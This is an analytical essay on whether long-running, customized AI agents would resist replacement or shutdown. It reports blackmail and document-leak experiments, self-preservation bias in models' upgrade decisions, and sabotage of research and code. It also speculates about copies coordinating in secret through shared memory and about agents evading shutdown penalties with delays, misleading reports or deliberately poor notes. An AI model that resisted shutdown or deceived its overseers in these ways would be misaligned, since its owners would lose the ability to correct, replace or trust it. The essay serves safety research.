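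What an agent counts as itself also matters. Arbel and colleagues propose giving AI agents a lasting legal identity, which they call an A-corp. If Anthropic stopped one instance of Claude while the Claude A-corp continued, the A-corp would not have shut down. An agent that wanted to be the one who makes users happy could then count the work of other instances as its own. But they concede that an instance might still care about its own existence. An agent with its own name and months of memories might be more likely to care, though they don't test this.

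### What models did when told about a successor

An experiment in Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* comes close to testing the replaceability argument. The researchers had 16 models from several developers each play Alex, an agent that reads a fictional company's email. Alex learns that an executive plans to replace it later that day and is having an affair. The researchers tried to leave blackmail as the only way for Alex to stop the replacement, for example by making the chief executive unreachable.

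In one version, Alex had instructions to serve American interests and its successor had the opposite goals. In the other, the successor had the same priorities as Alex and performed better. The researchers ran each version 100 times per model. These are the shares of runs in which the model attempted blackmail:

| Model | Successor with opposite goals | Successor with the same goals |
|---|---|---|
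| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | About 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% |
| Average of all 16 models | 62% | 33% |

The successor's goals seem to have mattered, since the average rate fell by almost half. But the researchers also gave Alex no goal of its own in the second version, so part of the fall may have come from removing Alex's instructions.

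The 33 per cent average is harder to reconcile with the argument. A better successor with the same priorities should serve Alex's goal at least as well as Alex, so Alex would have no instrumental reason for blackmail. Some models doubted the emails, and one wrote that it couldn't verify the claim about the successor's priorities. Others reasoned that shutting them down must be bad for the company because they had served it well, or simply asserted that self-preservation was critical. A duplicate therefore gives an agent little reason to accept shutdown if the agent doubts that the duplicate is real or doesn't reason carefully about it.

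A conflict of goals could also lead models to misbehave when they faced no threat of replacement. In another test, Anthropic guaranteed that the model would stay in place but had the company adopt a strategy that conflicted with the model's instructions. All 16 models leaked confidential documents to a supposed competitor in at least some runs. *Agentic Misalignment in Sub-Frontier Models* repeated the blackmail scenario with seven smaller models and found that they blackmailed only when they faced both a conflict of goals and a threat of shutdown.

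An essay on the website Human Progress dismisses the blackmail as role-play. It points out that nearly every detail of the scenario led towards blackmail and that Alex's colleagues wrote about the shutdown as if a friend were about to die. Models learn from stories, the essay argues, so they continued this one as a writer might. Anthropic acknowledged that it revised the scenario to make two of its own models more likely to misbehave, and said it knew of no such case in real use.

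But the models don't seem to have resorted to blackmail because they took the scenario to be fictional. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to decide first whether it was in a test, it blackmailed in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it said the situation was real and 6.5 per cent of those where it said it was in a test. These statements may not match the model's internal representation of the situation. Even if an agent is only role-playing, blackmail sent from a real email account causes the company much the same problem as intentional blackmail.

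In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models on a more ordinary decision, whether to upgrade software. In each of 1,000 scenarios, a new system scored slightly better than an old one, and each model decided twice, once as the old system and once as the new. The researchers counted how often a model recommended keeping the old system when it played the old one, but installing the new system when it played the new one. The rate ranged from 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7 per cent for a version of Grok 4, and was above 40 per cent for most models.

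Models were less reluctant to be replaced when they saw the successor as a continuation of themselves. When Migliarini and colleagues told one version of Qwen3-30B that the new system was a fine-tuned copy of the old one, its reluctance rate fell from 76.6 to 67.9 per cent. The rate for a version that reasons before answering fell from 33.2 to 16.7 per cent, but chance could explain much of that fall, because the rate without this information had a standard deviation of about 15 points between runs. In a test with real product names, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted Gemini 3 Pro as its replacement in 89 per cent of trials and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 27 per cent.

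The models may partly have argued for whichever side the prompt assigned them. But their decisions in the role of the new system were closer to their decisions as neutral observers, so most of the inconsistency came from their reluctance to be replaced when they were in the role of the old system. If working agents behave the same way, an owner might meet less resistance by moving an agent's memory to a new model than by starting again with a fresh copy.

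Developers can also change how a model reacts to replacement without making it easier to replace. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored zero on Anthropic's blackmail tests and similar ones, after Claude Opus 4 had blackmailed in up to 96 per cent of runs. Anthropic had changed its safety training. Each model ran as many copies of its own weights, so ease of replacement can't explain the difference. A zero score on these tests doesn't rule out other misbehaviour. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes later models that sabotaged code and assisted fraud in experiments.

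### Can a job change an agent's goals?

Different goals may give an agent the stronger reason to resist, and the easiest way to give two copies different goals is through their instructions, without any training. In the leak test, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 eight different goals, one at a time, including four pairs of opposites. The model leaked documents in 2 per cent of runs when told to put ethical principles first and in 84 per cent when told to promote individual autonomy. A single line in the instructions can therefore give two instances with the same weights conflicting goals, although the owner chose that line and can delete it.

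Instructions can also weaken the character that a developer trained into a model. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 was more likely to sabotage cancer research in a fictional test when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. They suggest that the new name moved the model away from its trained character. A business that names its assistant after itself might cause the same shift by accident, though we can't tell from one test how often this happens in ordinary products.

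It is harder to know whether an agent's work could give it goals that nobody chose. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes three ways this could happen.

An agent could learn whatever behaviour its job rewards. Developers can choose training tasks that don't reward bad behaviour, but an agent that updates its weights at work learns from whatever tasks its employer has. People paid by the hour sometimes become less honest about their hours, and salespeople can become more manipulative. The essay cites an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while hiding signs that an AI had written it. An agent in sales and one in accounting could become less alike because their jobs reward different behaviour.

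An agent could also reach a conclusion about its values and save it in its notes or weights. For example, it might notice that helping a customer conflicts with being honest and decide which matters more. Over time, an agent might replace several separate values with one simpler principle, which the essay calls value systematization. The essay's human example is someone who starts with ordinary moral beliefs and becomes a utilitarian, judging everything by its effect on total welfare. Two agents that met different hard cases might settle on different principles.

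Third, goals could spread between instances through shared notes or weight updates. An agent that wants influence over the future has a reason to pass this goal on to later instances, so such goals may spread more easily than others. Some chatbot personas have already persuaded users to post text that recreates them in other people's chats.

But an unwanted goal that spreads between instances makes them more alike. If every copy picked it up, each could still take another's place, and none would have much instrumental reason to mind losing another copy. The replaceability argument would still hold, but all of the operator's agents would have the wrong goal.

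The essay gives no estimate of how likely these changes are. Anthropic's work on reducing misbehaviour offers some indirect evidence of how much data it takes to change a model's values. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several sets of examples, then measured how often it misbehaved in fictional tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime:

| Training examples | Approximate size | Misbehaviour afterwards |
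|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| An AI behaves well in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| An AI behaves well and explains its values | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| An AI advises people facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

A working agent would produce three million tokens in only 50 days if it had one 60,000-token conversation a day, about the length of those in Dennis and colleagues' experiment. But the advice examples worked because Claude had rewritten each answer to fit the values Anthropic wanted. Without the rewriting, misbehaviour fell only to 19 per cent. Ordinary work records rarely explain why an action was right, so they may change a model's values less than the advice examples did.

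All of this training was meant to improve the model. Harmful training might work differently, since training on insecure code led to emergent misalignment, which suggests that it can. The Anthropic experiments also used examples people had designed for the purpose, so they don't show how months of accounting or sales work would affect an agent's values.

### Can character stay the same while knowledge changes?

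People often learn very different jobs without changing their basic values, and developers hope the same will be true of AI. The RLHF Book lecture *An Introduction to Character Training* defines character training as training that builds traits, values and manner into a model's weights. If this works well enough, a million customized instances could have different knowledge but the same character. If one were lost, work toward its goal would be delayed only while a substitute learned the job.

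*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* expresses cautious optimism that better character training will make it harder for later training to override a model's values. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel compares the problem to raising children. Children leave home and sometimes fall for strange ideologies, but parents hope that common sense and basic values will see them through.

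Some evidence suggests that trained character can last. Kutasov and colleagues trained versions of a smaller Claude model on documents about its constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have. They then gave these versions, and one without this training, further reinforcement learning. The benefits of the constitution training survived. But the reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, which the character training also encouraged. A harder test would reward the model for making sales, then check whether it still told customers the truth. RLHF Book describes character training as largely unexplored in public research as of mid-2026.

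### Goals that end at shutdown

Some arguments for optimism about AI don't depend on copies being interchangeable. The Human Progress essay argues that people wrongly expect machines to have the persistent goals that evolution gave living things. A chess program tries to win but doesn't resist being unplugged just before checkmate. The essay proposes giving AI conditional, time-limited goals, so that an agent pursues its task only while it is running and always subject to further instructions. It also suggests setting the agent's reward to zero if it resists shutdown.

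This challenges the replaceability argument's first premise, that the agent has a goal extending into the future. If the agent values only what it achieves before someone stops it, it loses nothing by being shut down, even if no substitute can do any of its work. An agent with ten years of unique experience could then be as easy to switch off as a chess program, because customization would make it valuable to its owner without giving it a reason to avoid shutdown.

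Training may not be able to produce such a goal. In the blackmail scenario, many models acted to prevent their shutdown without being instructed to protect themselves. A rule that sets the reward to zero also penalizes only the resistance that the developer detects. An agent could learn to resist through delays or misleading reports that don't trigger the penalty, much as Cursor's model learned to make invalid tool calls that carried no penalty.

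Owners of long-running agents also want them to pursue a goal for months and deal with obstacles on their own. Such an agent has to work around a broken server but stop when its owner tells it to. If training rewards only finished jobs, the agent loses a reward whenever a shutdown interrupts a job, and repeated training at work could gradually weaken the developer's built-in requirement that it stop when told.

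### Would varied copies be safer?

Copies that differ from one another are less likely to fail in the same way at the same time. Suppose that an operator runs 100 instances and that each has a 1 per cent chance of developing a serious fault. If they all share the fault or none does, there is a 1 per cent chance that all 100 fail together. If their faults are independent, the chance that all of them fail is practically zero, but the chance that at least one fails is

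$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

The expected number of faulty instances is one in both cases. Variety therefore helps when the worst outcome requires many instances to fail at once, such as every bank's assistant approving the same kind of fraud. It makes things worse when one faulty instance could do great damage alone, because variety makes an operator much more likely to have at least one.

Real copies would fall between these extremes. Customized instances of one base model would start with any faults its original training left, and learning different things at work wouldn't necessarily remove them. Even models from different companies can fail in similar ways, as they did in the blackmail experiment.

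Different goals would also affect how well instances could work together against their operators. Copies that share a goal have little reason to protect themselves individually, but good reason to help one another protect the goal. If their goals differ, they can rely on each other less, and some might report another copy's plan. But each would have more reason to protect itself, so the operator might face more attempts at resistance from agents less able to coordinate.

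Variety also makes it harder to use one copy to check another. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* considers safety plans in which a second copy of a model reviews an agent's work. If the agent has months of memory and the reviewer doesn't, the reviewer may lack information the agent has. Giving the reviewer the same memory would fix this, but if people can't read the memory, the two copies could use it to coordinate in secret.

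### The owner's reasons for keeping an agent

An owner may be reluctant to replace an agent even if the agent has no goals. Patel's comparison with firing an experienced employee is about what the owner loses, and that loss would be the same even if the agent were indifferent to being switched off. People similarly hesitate to abandon an old spreadsheet that runs their business, although the spreadsheet does nothing to prevent its replacement.

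When a substitute has less know-how, the work gets done more slowly, and the owner and the agent lose in similar ways. Their interests can diverge when the agent's goals have changed. In the records example, the agent would lose 70 per cent of what it values if the owner replaced it with a copy whose only goal was a working system. The owner, who wanted a working system all along, might be better off.

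An owner's reluctance to replace an agent can still be dangerous. Suppose the records agent does work worth $10,000 a month, and replacing it with a fresh copy would cost the owner 1.5 months of work, or $15,000. If the owner discovers a 1 per cent chance that the agent will cause $1 million of damage, the expected damage is $10,000, so keeping the agent looks cheaper. The owner would count less of the damage if some of it fell on other people. An agent that wanted to stay could exploit this by keeping poor notes, which would make any substitute slower to learn the job.

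A good backup makes it easier for the owner to act. Under the same assumptions, restoring a version from one month ago would cost about $400 in lost work. If the fault had developed more slowly and the last safe version was four months old, restoring it would cost about $6,700, which is still less than the expected damage. However, the owner would need to know when the fault began and stop the restored agent from learning it again.
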